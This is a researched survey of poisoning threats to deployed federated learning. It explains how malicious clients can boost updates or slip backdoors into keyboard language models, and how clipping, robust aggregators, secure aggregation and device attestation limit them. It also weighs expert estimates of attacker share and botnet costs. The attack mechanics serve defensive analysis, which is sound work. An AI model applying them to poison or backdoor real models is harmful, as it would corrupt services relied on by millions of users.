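# How realistic are poisoning threats to deployed federated learning?

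## How federated learning works and how a client can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate devices or organisations. Each participant, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model. Google researchers McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They proposed it for phones, which hold photos and typing that would be good training data but are often too private or too large to upload. Google later used it on Android for next-word prediction, emoji suggestion, smart text selection and smart replies, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026).

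Keeping the data on the client protects its owner, but the server then cannot check what the client trained on, or whether it trained at all. A client can therefore send a harmful update on purpose, which researchers call poisoning. Such attacks succeed in many simulations. How well they would work against a deployed system depends on how many clients an attacker can control, how often the server selects them, and what the server does with the updates it receives.

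### One training round

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. The server holds the current list and improves it in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by several dozen researchers, describes the typical sequence. For a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word, the sequence is as follows.

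1. The server selects some number of clients, n, from the whole eligible population, N. Phones usually offer themselves only when they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected phones download the current model and a training program.
3. Each phone runs the program on what its owner has typed. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, works through the examples in small batches and nudges the parameters after each batch so as to reduce the prediction error.
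4. Each phone sends back its update, meaning its parameters after local training minus the parameters it downloaded, and the server averages the updates.
5. The server adds the average to the current model. The result is the new global model, and the next round starts from there.

The averaging in step 4 gives more weight to clients with more data. Write w for the current model, u₁ to uₙ for the updates, and d₁ to dₙ for the number of training examples on each selected client. Then

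new w = w + (d₁u₁ + d₂u₂ + … + dₙuₙ) / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

If every client holds the same amount of data, this is the ordinary mean. Some systems also multiply the average by a step size before adding it, but the examples below use a step size of 1. Plain averaging means combining updates in this way with no protection.

Avent and colleagues roughly estimate that training a model on mobile devices takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each, and lasts one to ten days. During training, a separate model makes suggestions to users. Engineers test the finished model, compare it with its predecessor on some devices, and then release it in stages, so an attacker's changes have to survive these checks as well as the training.

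The classic round is no longer the only design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* presents a newer Google system that follows a 2024 definition of federated learning. That definition is based on privacy principles and doesn't specify which component does which part of the work. The attacks described here target the classic round.

### Phones and organisations

Cross-device federated learning trains across thousands to billions of user devices, and the keyboard is the standard example. Cross-silo federated learning trains across roughly 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals that want a shared diagnostic model but cannot pool patient records.

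Cross-device and cross-silo federated learning offer an attacker very different opportunities. A server that selects a few thousand phones per round from hundreds of millions will probably never select the same phone twice, and will never select most phones. Organisations in a consortium usually take part in every round, so one malicious hospital among ten of equal size supplies a tenth of the average each time and can adapt its attack as training goes on. Avent and colleagues note that controlling a single client may be insignificant in the cross-device setting but have an enormous effect in the cross-silo setting.

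### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can change

A malicious client may be compromised or fake. A compromised client is a genuine participant that the attacker has taken over, or whose data the attacker controls. A fake client is one the attacker has created without a genuine user, perhaps with software that imitates a phone. The malicious share, M, is the percentage of all clients that are malicious.

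An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. On the keyboard, it would make everyone's suggestions worse. A competitor might want that, and even a modest drop in accuracy could be useful. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that a provider whose model reaches about 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have had 85%, because it has no reliable benchmark. Tests before release are much more likely to catch an attack that ruins the model.

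A backdoor makes the model err on inputs the attacker chooses while it works normally on the rest. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant after "my favorite restaurant is". Overall accuracy hardly changes, so the provider gets little warning from the usual measurements and does not know which phrase to test.

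An attacker can pursue either aim through data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data on a client, which then runs the genuine training code. Somebody can do this without technical skill by typing the restaurant's name into their own phone a few thousand times. In model poisoning, the attacker replaces the update itself, for example by breaking into the phone's software and sending numbers computed elsewhere. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, since the attacker can directly send any update that poisoned data could produce. But it requires far more access to the device, so an attacker can probably do it on fewer devices.

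### Why one update can move a plain average anywhere

Suppose that ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and look at a single parameter. Nine honest clients each send an update of +1. The attacker controls the tenth and wants the average to come out at −5. For that, the ten updates have to add up to −50. The honest clients contribute +9, so the attacker sends −59:

(9 × 1 − 59) / 10 = −5

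The attacker can do the same for every parameter at once, and for any target. To bring the average of n updates to a target U, the malicious client sends n × U minus the sum of the other updates. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that one client can do this under any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, so changing the weights does not prevent the attack. (In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that may behave in any way.) They concluded that a single malicious participant can stop training from ever settling on a good model.

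The proof by Blanchard and colleagues assumes that the malicious participant knows what all the others have sent and takes part in every round. The attacker doesn't need that knowledge late in training, when honest updates are small enough to ignore. They can take the difference between the model they want and the current one and multiply it by the number of clients in the round, a multiplier that Sun and colleagues call a boost factor. The assumption that the attacker takes part in every round matters a great deal on phones, where a malicious client may get only one round and honest clients then have hundreds of rounds in which to undo the attacker's change.

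### Limiting and discarding updates

Boosting has a side effect that helps the defender. With 1,000 equal clients in a round, the attacker has to multiply the intended change by 1,000, and the resulting update is far longer than an honest one. The length (or norm) of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Norm bounding, also called clipping, shrinks any update that exceeds a set limit before the server averages:

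clipped u = u × min(1, limit / length of u)

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes the rule in this form, as one step of a privacy technique that also adds random noise. If the limit is 5 and a client sends an update of two numbers, (30, 40), the update's length is √(900 + 1,600) = 50. The server multiplies it by 5/50 and gets (3, 4), which has a length of 5. An honest update of (1, 2) has a length of about 2.2, below the limit, so the server leaves it unchanged.

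In the ten-client example, a limit of 2 turns the attacker's −59 into −2. The average becomes (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7, compared with 1 in an honest round, so the attacker slows the training a little but cannot reverse it. With equal weights, m malicious clients in a round of n can contribute at most m/n times the limit to the average. The damage in a round now depends on the proportion of its clients that are malicious, which was irrelevant under plain averaging.

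Clipping shortens an update without changing its direction. An attacker who knows or guesses the limit can send an update of exactly that length whenever the server selects one of their clients. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows the limit when they test the defence.

Robust aggregators go further and discard or down-weight updates that look unusual. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed trimmed mean, which drops a set number of the largest and smallest client values for each parameter and averages the rest. Multi-Krum scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and averages the lowest-scoring updates. In the ten-client example, trimming one value from each end removes the −59 and restores an average of 1.

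These rules are harder to use than clipping because they require an estimate of how many clients will be malicious. The server must also see individual updates, which some systems deliberately prevent with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined result. Secure aggregation also stops the server from clipping updates itself. Clients would instead have to prove that their updates respect the limit, and Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that efficient ways to do this were still being researched.

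No aggregation rule can recover the average of the honest updates perfectly. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by its worst-case squared error relative to the natural spread of the honest updates. On that scale, every rule has an error of at least f/(n − 2f) when f of n clients are malicious. Even the best possible defence therefore has an error of at least about 0.33 when 200 of 1,000 clients are malicious (20%), compared with about 0.001 when one is (0.1%). The paper also gives the first proof that Multi-Krum, as practitioners now define it, is robust.

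### The dispute over the malicious share

Much of the attack literature assumes that a large share of clients are malicious. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) is an influential example. Its default experiment has 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and all take part in every round. The malicious clients send updates designed to get past the server's robust aggregator and push the model in the opposite direction to the one it would otherwise take. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition test, attackers who knew only what was on their own clients raised the error rate from 11% to 75% under Krum, the parent rule of Multi-Krum, and from 6% to 14% under trimmed mean. These are serious failures for rules that came with mathematical guarantees. However, the researchers report that the attacks begin to work well only once the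 malicious share passes 10 to 15%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that earlier work on untargeted attacks and defences had assumed that 20 to 50% of clients were malicious, in simulations with only 50 to 100 clients. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so they calculated that an attacker would have to control 250 million Android devices to reach a malicious share of 25%. They estimated that a realistic share is 0.1% or less. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they had unusual knowledge of such systems and some interest in the answer, though neither affects the Gboard calculation.

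Designers can use high shares of malicious clients to find the point at which a defence breaks, and Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the high shares mainly to this kind of worst-case analysis. The results are misleading as a forecast for phones, though, because an experiment in which all 100 clients take part in every round is much more like a large consortium of organisations than a keyboard app training across phones.

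Despite this criticism, some research still assumes that a large share of clients are malicious. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) makes 20% of clients malicious by default, while acknowledging that this means about 200,000 devices in a system of one million participants. It suggests that malware could reach that many if each infected phone attacked independently. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) repeats the criticism of shares of 20 to 50%, and adds that many attacks also assume a fixed number of malicious clients in the rounds they poison.

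Fang and colleagues justified large shares of malicious clients differently, arguing that an attacker can inject many fake devices instead of taking over real phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep such clients out. They argue that a provider that lets in millions of fake accounts should, before deploying federated learning, improve its attestation, the checks that give a server evidence that a request comes from a genuine device and app.

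## Expert estimates of how many clients an attacker can compromise

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of participating phones for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The estimates differ because the two attacks need very different access to a phone. The researchers first sorted possible attackers by objective, knowledge and capability to decide which ones matter in practice.

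### Eight possible attackers

An attacker's objective involves three choices: whether to disrupt the service for ordinary users or slip a specially prepared input past the model, whether to cause errors on particular inputs or on nearly all of them, and whether it matters which wrong answer comes out. An untargeted attacker wants to disrupt the service by causing errors on nearly all inputs, and doesn't care which wrong answers come out. The researchers consider only this objective, so their list of attackers leaves out backdoors.

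Attackers differ in knowledge and capability. They may or may not see the model's parameters during training, and they may hold every client's data or only the data on malicious clients. The researchers dismiss access to every client's data as impractical, so the only remaining difference in knowledge is whether the attacker sees the model. Attackers can change either the data or the update, and can do so once before training starts or repeatedly while adapting to the model. These three two-way choices give eight types of attacker, of which the researchers keep two.

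| What the attacker changes | Sees the model? | When | Verdict of Shejwalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | No | Once | Contradictory: control of the update brings sight of the model |
| Update | No | Repeatedly | Contradictory, for the same reason |
| Update | Yes | Once | Unreasonable: this attacker could adapt and do more harm |
| Update | Yes | Repeatedly | **Practical** |
| Data | No | Once | **Practical** |
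| Data | No | Repeatedly | Impractical: without the model there is nothing to adapt to |
| Data | Yes | Once | Unreasonable: this attacker could send poisoned updates instead |
| Data | Yes | Repeatedly | Unreasonable, for the same reason |

An attacker can't easily see the model being trained on phones. The keyboard's everyday suggestions come from a separate model, so using the app reveals nothing about the one in training. To see that model, an attacker has to break into enough phones that the server picks at least one of them in most rounds. The researchers reason that anyone with that much access would use the strongest attack available, which is to send poisoned updates and keep adjusting them.

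Some attackers fall between those who see the model and those who don't. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes one who has only an out-of-date copy, from a round that one of their clients joined. Such an attacker might break into a single phone of their own, take the copy, and use it to design poisoned text for many other phones that they cannot break into. An attacker who never sees the model in training can also check what the released keyboard suggests and change the poisoned text before the provider trains a replacement. Both attackers are more capable than the blind, one-time data poisoner on the list. But neither gains extra phones this way, so the estimates of the malicious share stay the same.

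### Where 0.1% and 0.01% come from

The two percentages are part of a longer list of settings that the researchers consider practical and compare with those in earlier work on untargeted attacks.

| Setting | Practical range, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| All clients | About 1,000 to 10 billion devices, or 2 to 100 organisations | 50 to 100 |
| Clients in each round | A small fraction of the devices, or all the organisations | All |
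| Malicious share | Up to 0.1% for data poisoning, up to 0.01% for model poisoning | 20 to 50% |
| Poisoned examples on one malicious client | Up to 100 times an honest client's average | About an honest client's average |

The last row is more favorable to the attacker than earlier work was, while the other rows make the attacker's task harder. The share of malicious clients differs most, by a factor of at least 200.

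The researchers write "on order of up to" before both percentages, so these are orders of magnitude, not sharp limits. They say the ranges come from recent surveys and discussion among experts. They cite a 2019 paper on the design of Google's own system, notes from a workshop on federated learning that Google held in 2020, and the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. The survey supports the higher percentage for data poisoning, since it observes that many more clients may be able to poison data than updates. But it lists "what is a reasonable fraction of clients to assume might be compromised" among its open questions.

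The sources also overlap. Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, the two Google researchers among the four who set the ceilings, both contributed to the survey, and Ramage also co-wrote the system paper. They may have seen evidence that they cannot publish, but 0.1% and 0.01% are still the judgements of a small, closely connected group and were not derived from counts of infected phones.

Other researchers have made similar judgements without giving a number. Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, write that the share of malicious clients may be extremely small where there are hundreds of millions of devices, and higher where a few organisations train together. Many of them also worked at Google, and Kairouz was again among them. *RoFL* (2021), a study of robustness under secure aggregation, argues that an attacker is unlikely to keep control of a large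 fraction of the clients in each round, because the server selects clients at random from a much larger pool. This argument depends on the pool being too large for anyone to control much of it, since if 20% of the pool is malicious, 20% of the clients in each round will be malicious on average.

*Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022), by contrast, assumes that 20% of clients are malicious and calls that "practical in current deployments". SplitFed is a variant of federated learning that divides the model between clients and server. The paper's example is a group of hospitals training a cancer detector. Two malicious hospitals out of ten would make 20%, but the example gives no reason to expect the same share among phones.

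The ceilings have nevertheless become something of a standard. *BadSampler* (2024), which presents a new poisoning attack, adopts the whole list as its "production FL parameters" and keeps its experiments within every range. Its results are therefore more relevant to phones than those of a simulation with 20 malicious clients out of 100. But the paper adds no support for the ceilings, because it uses them without checking them.

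### What a large botnet would cost

Shejwalkar and colleagues support the low upper limits by arguing that compromising many clients is expensive. An attacker who wants many malicious clients needs a botnet, a network of devices under remote control. They could buy phones for about $25 each and root them, which means removing the restrictions on altering the system software. They could also rent access to an undetected botnet, or build one by compromising a popular app or software development kit and using unpatched security holes to stay on the phones.

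In a population of one billion clients, controlling 0.01% would take 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. Controlling 20% would take 200 million phones and cost $5 billion. The attacker would also have to root the phones and keep them charged and connected so that they qualify for training.

This arithmetic is a strong argument against 20% but only weakly supports any particular lower figure. At the same prices, compromising 0.1% of a billion clients would cost $25 million, and compromising 1% would cost $250 million. A government or very large company that badly wanted the result could pay $25 million, and perhaps $250 million.

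The price per client is also uncertain. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) assumes that an attacker can take over a device in an existing botnet for $1. Houmansadr was also one of the four researchers behind the ceilings. The paper's example involves traffic cameras and wi-fi routers, not phones, and assumes that only 1% of the devices have the target application. The attacker doesn't know which ones, so they have to buy 100 devices, for $100, to get one genuine client. At that price, 100,000 genuine clients would cost $10 million. If half of the devices had the application, as might be true of a very popular keyboard, each genuine client would cost $2 and the whole set $200,000. The estimated cost of compromising the same 0.01% of clients therefore varies by a factor of 50, depending on how common the app is assumed to be.

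Running the botnet costs money too. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that it has to evade anti-malware scanners and anti-abuse services such as SafetyNet, which was Android's attestation service when they wrote. The attacker may also have to pay skilled engineers to maintain the malicious code as the app changes and to work out what each new training task does. These costs probably depend much less on the number of phones than the purchase price does, and they may be the larger obstacle for an attacker who can get the phones cheaply.

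The researchers add that a team with this much access has better uses for it, such as stealing login details, defrauding advertisers or banks, or holding data to ransom. This seems right for criminals who want money, and it may be the best explanation of why they would not attack federated learning. It is less persuasive for a competitor who wants to make a rival's product worse, or for someone who wants a keyboard to favour a political slogan.

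They also suggest that the team could imitate a poisoned model by altering the app's behaviour on the phones it controls. That would affect only those phones, while a successful poisoning attack from 100,000 phones would reach all one billion users, so an attacker who wants to affect many users would have a reason to prefer poisoning.

### Insiders who could reach a large share

A company employee who can slip malicious code into an app update might put it on a tenth of all phones or more without buying anything. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that this is a more plausible way than a botnet to reach that share. But they argue that such an insider would probably control the training server as well, and so could change the model directly and wouldn't need malicious clients. Attack papers usually assume an honest server, so this insider falls outside their scope.

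The argument works well for an employee with broad access, but less well for an outside supplier. Many apps include software libraries from other companies, so a malicious or hacked supplier could run code inside the app on every client without any access to the server. The attacker would need to get the code past the provider's reviews, and could then do much worse than poison a model. Still, an attacker could in principle compromise a double-digit percentage of clients while the server remains honest, and the ceilings of 0.1% and 0.01% do not allow for this.

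### Whether the ceilings apply to smaller apps

The cost argument depends on the number of phones an attacker needs, but the ceilings are expressed as percentages. In a smaller population, an attacker needs proportionally fewer phones to reach the same percentage. The table below uses $25 per phone and counts the attacker's phones as part of the population.

| All clients | 0.01% malicious | 1% malicious | 20% malicious |
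|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100,000 phones, $2.5 million | 10 million phones, $250 million | 200 million phones, $5 billion |
| 1 million | 100 phones, $2,500 | 10,000 phones, $250,000 | 200,000 phones, $5 million |
| 100,000 | 10 phones, $250 | 1,000 phones, $25,000 | 20,000 phones, $500,000 |
| 1,000 | Less than one phone | 10 phones, $250 | 200 phones, $5,000 |

In an app with 100,000 clients, an attacker can reach the supposed 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning with ten phones and $250. With $25,000, they can reach 100 times that ceiling. The 100,000 phones that make up 0.01% of a billion clients would make up 10% of a million. In a population of 1,000 clients, the smallest that Shejwalkar and colleagues call practical, a single malicious phone is 0.1% of the clients, ten times their ceiling for model poisoning.

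*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives one million to ten billion devices as the typical range for training across devices, and few apps are nearly as large as Gboard. In a population of one million, compromising 0.01% of devices, or 100 devices, costs $2,500.

A percentage does carry over from large apps to small ones if the attacker relies on malware that spreads regardless of the app. If malware has infected 0.01% of all phones at random, then about 0.01% of any app's users have an infected phone, whether the app has a billion users or 100,000. For an attacker who wants genuine users with genuine data, each client costs more in a small app. If only one infected phone in 10,000 has the app, then at $1 per phone each genuine client costs $10,000, a hundred times what Mozaffari and colleagues assume.

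But Mozaffari and colleagues point out that a botnet's owner doesn't have to wait for genuine users, and can install the target application on devices that lack it and fill them with synthetic data. Each malicious client then costs $1 again, however rare the app is. Phones that the attacker buys are real hardware but have no genuine users, so they also count as fake clients, even though Shejwalkar and colleagues include them in the cost of a "compromised client botnet". The percentage ceilings are therefore more plausible for clients that the attacker takes over than for clients that the attacker adds.

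Engineering costs still give small apps some protection. Ten phones may cost $250, but working out how the app trains its model and writing code that sends convincing updates could cost far more. A small app is also a less valuable target, though it may have weaker defences and change its code less often. Mozaffari and colleagues expect well-protected applications such as Gboard and Apple's Siri to keep out large numbers of fake clients, but think that applications built on other companies' code may be vulnerable.

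Even large providers still have work to do on checking their clients. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), a group of Google researchers that again includes Kairouz and Ramage, note that "even verification of client-side work can be difficult". They describe checking which code a device is running as possible but hard, and list mutual checks between client and server code as a goal for 2025 onwards. They were writing about privacy, and did not estimate how many clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep fake clients out, and this assumption matters far more for a small app. If an app has a billion clients, buying enough phones to control 1% of them would be very expensive, even if the provider checked nothing. If it has 100,000, the price of phones is hardly an obstacle, so the provider has to rely on its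 checks.

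## What published accounts of deployed systems show

Google, Apple and Meta have each described a federated learning system running on users' phones. Their engineers wrote mainly about speed, personalisation and privacy, and only briefly about poisoning. But Google and Meta published many of the numbers an attacker would face: how many phones train one model, how many contribute at a time, and how often the same phone can return.

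### Populations, rounds and repeat participation

All three companies train only on phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google also required a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. Google and Apple use attestation to keep out devices that aren't genuine. Apple accepts only phones whose owners have opted in to its data collection programme, according to *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021).

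In 2019, Google's system had about 10 million daily active devices across several applications. Tens of thousands of phones might check in as ready in a given time window, and the server typically picked a few hundred at random. To train Gboard's next-word model, the system ran 3,000 rounds in five days with data from 1.5 million users, an average of 500 users per round if nobody took part twice.

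By 2023 the rounds were much larger. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty Gboard models, trained with a target of 6,500 phones per round. Google trains these models separately for different languages and countries, so each has its own population of phones. After taking part, a phone must wait 48 to 144 hours before joining again.

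*Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's system, in which phones start and finish training independently and the server produces a new model whenever a set number of updates has arrived. That number was 100 in the main experiments, which had a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. One malicious update is therefore one of 100 in an average at Meta, compared with one of 6,500 at Google, but any particular batch of 100 is also much less likely to contain one.

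| Model | Population | Phones per round | Rounds | Limit on one phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard next-word model, 2019 | 1.5 million took part | A few hundred | 3,000 | Server suggests when to reconnect |
| Gboard, Portuguese in Portugal, 2023 | 0.83 million | 6,500 | 530 | 48-hour wait, at most 8 rounds |
| Gboard, Spanish in Spain, 2023 | 4.21 million | 6,500 | 1,900 | 144-hour wait, at most 3 rounds |
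| Gboard, English in India, 2023 | 7.72 million | 6,500 | 1,290 | 96-hour wait, at most 6 rounds |
| Gboard, Portuguese in Brazil, 2023 | 16.6 million | 6,500 | 3,600 | 144-hour wait, at most 3 rounds |
| Meta language model, 2021 | Nearly 100 million | 100 updates per new model | No fixed rounds | Phone keeps its own participation history |

The Gboard populations are Google's estimates, because phones join and leave. Apple has published no comparable figures for its deployed system. Paulik and colleagues explain only that the server sets a sampling rate for each task, which controls how many phones attempt it.

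These populations weaken one of the arguments that high malicious shares are unrealistic. Shejwalkar and colleagues equate a 25% share with 250 million phones by treating all of Gboard's installations as one population, but each published Gboard model trains on a small part of that total. For the model used in Portugal, 25% of the population is about 207,500 phones, which would cost $5.2 million at $25 each. The supposed ceiling of 0.01% for model poisoning is 83 phones, or about $2,100.

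The attacker's phones would need the right language and country, which rules out most of an ordinary botnet, and the attack would reach only the people who use that model. A 25% share still looks very unlikely, but an attacker targeting only one language could cheaply exceed 0.01% if the phones pass Google's checks.

An attacker's share of the phones can also differ from their share of the places in training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes a Japanese model for Google's Gboard that the older system trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point in that period, only 8.5 million (24%) contributed. The server was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular times. An attacker could exploit this by leaving phones plugged in and idle all day.

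The waiting period limits that advantage. Training the model for English in India involved about 8.4 million places (1,290 rounds × 6,500) for an estimated 7.72 million phones, an average of 1.1 each. A phone that was always available could have taken part up to six times, so an attacker's phones might have had more than five times the influence their numbers alone would give them. In Spain the longer wait left almost no advantage, because phones took part an average of 2.9 times and could do so at most three times.

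However, the timer that enforces the wait runs on the phone. It limits an attacker who only types poisoned text, but one who has modified the phone's software may be able to bypass it. Xu and colleagues do not describe any backup check on the server.

### Clipping for privacy

Google clips each phone's update to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one client's data can affect the trained model. The system adds random noise to hide each client's contribution, and clipping keeps each contribution small enough for the noise to hide. Clipping is the same operation as norm bounding, a simple poisoning defence, so some production systems already apply that defence for privacy reasons.

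For the next-word model in British English, Xu and colleagues limited the length of each update to 5. They added noise with a standard deviation of 35 (7 times the limit) to the sum of the updates, then divided by the target number of phones, 6,500. One phone whose update respects the limit can therefore move the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. This version of averaging gives every phone the same weight, so an attacker gains no weight by filling a phone with thousands of poisoned examples.

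The evidence for clipping in production is strongest for Gboard. By 2023, all of its neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees, and Google required such guarantees for launching any new neural language model in the keyboard. Daly and colleagues counted more than thirty such models in 2024. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) reports further launches with an improved method of adding noise.

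Apple probably clips too, but the public record is less complete. Paulik and colleagues describe adding noise on the phone and on the server, without naming the clipping step. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports a clipping limit of 0.1 for a model that chooses which app should answer a request to Apple's virtual assistant. That figure comes from simulations on centrally held data, which the team ran to choose settings for training on real phones. They tried between 1,000 and 150,000 devices per round and found that 5,000 to 10,000 over 500 rounds worked well.

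There is no public evidence that Meta clips updates in production. Huba and colleagues left differential privacy to future work. *Applied Federated Learning* (2022) presents a design with differential privacy that Meta was still "exploring and testing". *Green Federated Learning* (2023) reports experiments on Meta's production software with two methods, both of which combine updates by weighted averaging. Meta may have added clipping since then.

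Even Google's clipping for privacy differs somewhat from the defence that poisoning researchers have in mind. In the procedure that Xu and colleagues publish, the phone clips its own update before sending it. This limits an attacker who poisons only the data, but one who replaces the update can skip the clipping step. The privacy guarantee still holds, because it covers only "well-behaved clients" and a misbehaving phone doesn't expose anyone else's data. The model's accuracy has no such protection unless the server also checks the length of each update.

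Google could enforce the clipping limit wherever its server has access to individual updates, and may already have done so. But for two of the models, US English and Spanish in Spain, Google also used secure aggregation, which prevented the server from clipping individual updates. Simulations in which the server enforces the limit on every client therefore describe data poisoning at Google better than model poisoning.

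### Moving the work into trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps its data hidden from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Meta's system uses one on the server for secure aggregation. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a system for agriculture that combines updates from computers on farms inside similar hardware. In both systems, clients verify that the server is running the expected program, which protects their data from the operator. However, the clients still compute their own updates, and the server cannot use the hardware to check that they did so honestly.

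Intel's OpenFL software was designed to use protected hardware on the clients so that the server can confirm which code produced an update before accepting it. This would make model poisoning much harder, but it wouldn't stop data poisoning.

In Google's newer system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, phones encrypt their training data and upload it, and protected hardware on Google's servers does all the training. Phones no longer send model updates, so model poisoning in the usual sense is impossible and an attacker has to rely on data poisoning. The server-side program can also enforce any limit on each phone's contribution, so the system doesn't rely on phones to do the clipping.

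The new system also chooses when to use each upload, so phones that are always available lose their advantage. When Google trained a Japanese model this way, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. For an English model, one device could contribute to at most three of 5,000 rounds, compared with eight under the old system.

An attacker who controls a phone's software could upload invented text directly, without typing it or computing anything. Google's staff cannot check the uploads for suspicious phrases, because only programs approved before the upload can decrypt them. Such a program could in principle filter out suspicious data, but the privacy rules would limit what it could report.

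Google uses the system in production for Gboard and has trained models of up to 10 million parameters with it. If other operators adopt it, much of the research on model poisoning across phones will matter less, and data poisoning will matter more.

### What the software platforms offer

Most organisations that want to use federated learning will not build a system like Google's, so they may depend on the protections in existing software. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists the features of 14 platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. All offer plain averaging, and the paper lists no other way of combining updates for five of them. It lists no security guarantee against poisoning for eleven.

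The other three offer robust aggregators. IBM FL has Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the academic platform Flower have both Krum and Bulyan, a later rule that combines Krum-style selection with trimming. The table below groups the platforms by the purpose the paper gives for each.

| Purpose | No poisoning defence listed | Robust aggregators offered |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployments | FATE, MindsporeFL, PySyft, FedLearner | IBM FL |
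| Deployments and simulations | PaddleFL, FedML | FedScope |
| Simulations only | TensorFlow Federated, FLUTE, FedScale, FedLab, PFLlib | Flower |

The researchers conclude that practitioners have not adopted most of the defences that academics propose, and attribute this to the defences being complex, needing too much computation and requiring extra infrastructure. Their conclusion is plausible, but the list of 14 platforms is weak evidence for it. Six of the platforms only simulate federated learning, so their lack of defences puts no users at risk. Two of the eight that can run real deployments offer robust aggregators.

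A platform's features also don't show what an operator runs. A company may leave Krum switched off in IBM FL, or may have written its own defence for FATE. The list omits the production systems at Apple and Meta, and includes Google only through its simulator, TensorFlow Federated. The entry for TensorFlow Federated lists no security guarantee, although Xu and colleagues released an implementation of their privacy method for it, including the clipping that Gboard uses.

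The original list has a separate column for differential privacy, which 12 of the 14 platforms support. Many of them may therefore be able to clip updates, even if they don't advertise clipping as a defence against poisoning. The list shows no secure aggregation for five of the nine industrial platforms. Their servers presumably have access to individual updates, so an operator could add a robust aggregator without redesigning the system.

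### What outsiders cannot see

No operator in these accounts has published the number of updates it rejected as suspicious, or any record of attempted abuse. Bonawitz and colleagues mention that Google logs how many devices it accepts and rejects in each round. Those counts would be hard to interpret even if Google released them, since the server turns away most phones only because it already has enough.

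Clipping limits are also mostly unpublished, but this may not hinder an attacker much. Xu and colleagues found that similar limits suited several Gboard models, so 5 would be a reasonable guess for others trained in the same way. The phone does the clipping, so its software must have access to the limit, and an attacker who has broken into a single phone could read it there.

Even the companies may lack some evidence of poisoning. Google's older system holds updates in memory and stores only the combined result, so that nobody can later steal or inspect an individual's contribution. Apple stores encrypted updates temporarily and removes the details that would link them to a device. These practices protect privacy but make it difficult to investigate a poisoned model afterwards. An operator might see a model perform badly in a live test and discard it without learning whether an attacker was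 responsible.

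## Device attestation and recorded numbers of infected and fake devices

Without operators' counts of malicious clients, estimates of the malicious share have to rely on indirect evidence. Attestation determines which devices an attacker can use. Google and security companies have measured how many Android devices carry harmful software, and some of those devices could in principle join federated training.

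### How a phone proves that it is genuine

Attestation relies on digital signatures because modified software could falsely report that a phone is genuine. A device signs data with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes how this works on Apple devices. For a keyboard app on an iPhone, the steps would be as follows.

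1. The app asks the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the phone's hardware, to create a pair of keys. The private key stays there.
2. The training server sends the app a challenge, which is a random value that the server uses only once. This makes it harder for an attacker to reuse an old statement.
3. The phone sends Apple data about its hardware, recorded when it started up. Apple checks the data and returns a signed statement that covers the public key, the app's identity and the challenge.
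4. The server checks that the signatures lead back to Apple, that the challenge is the one it sent, and that the app is the right one. If so, it stores the public key.
5. Whenever the app sends data later, it signs the data with the private key. The server checks the signature, a new challenge and a counter that must rise each time.

An operator could use the last step to tie every model update to a phone that has already passed. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* also tells developers to make sure no other user has registered the same key.

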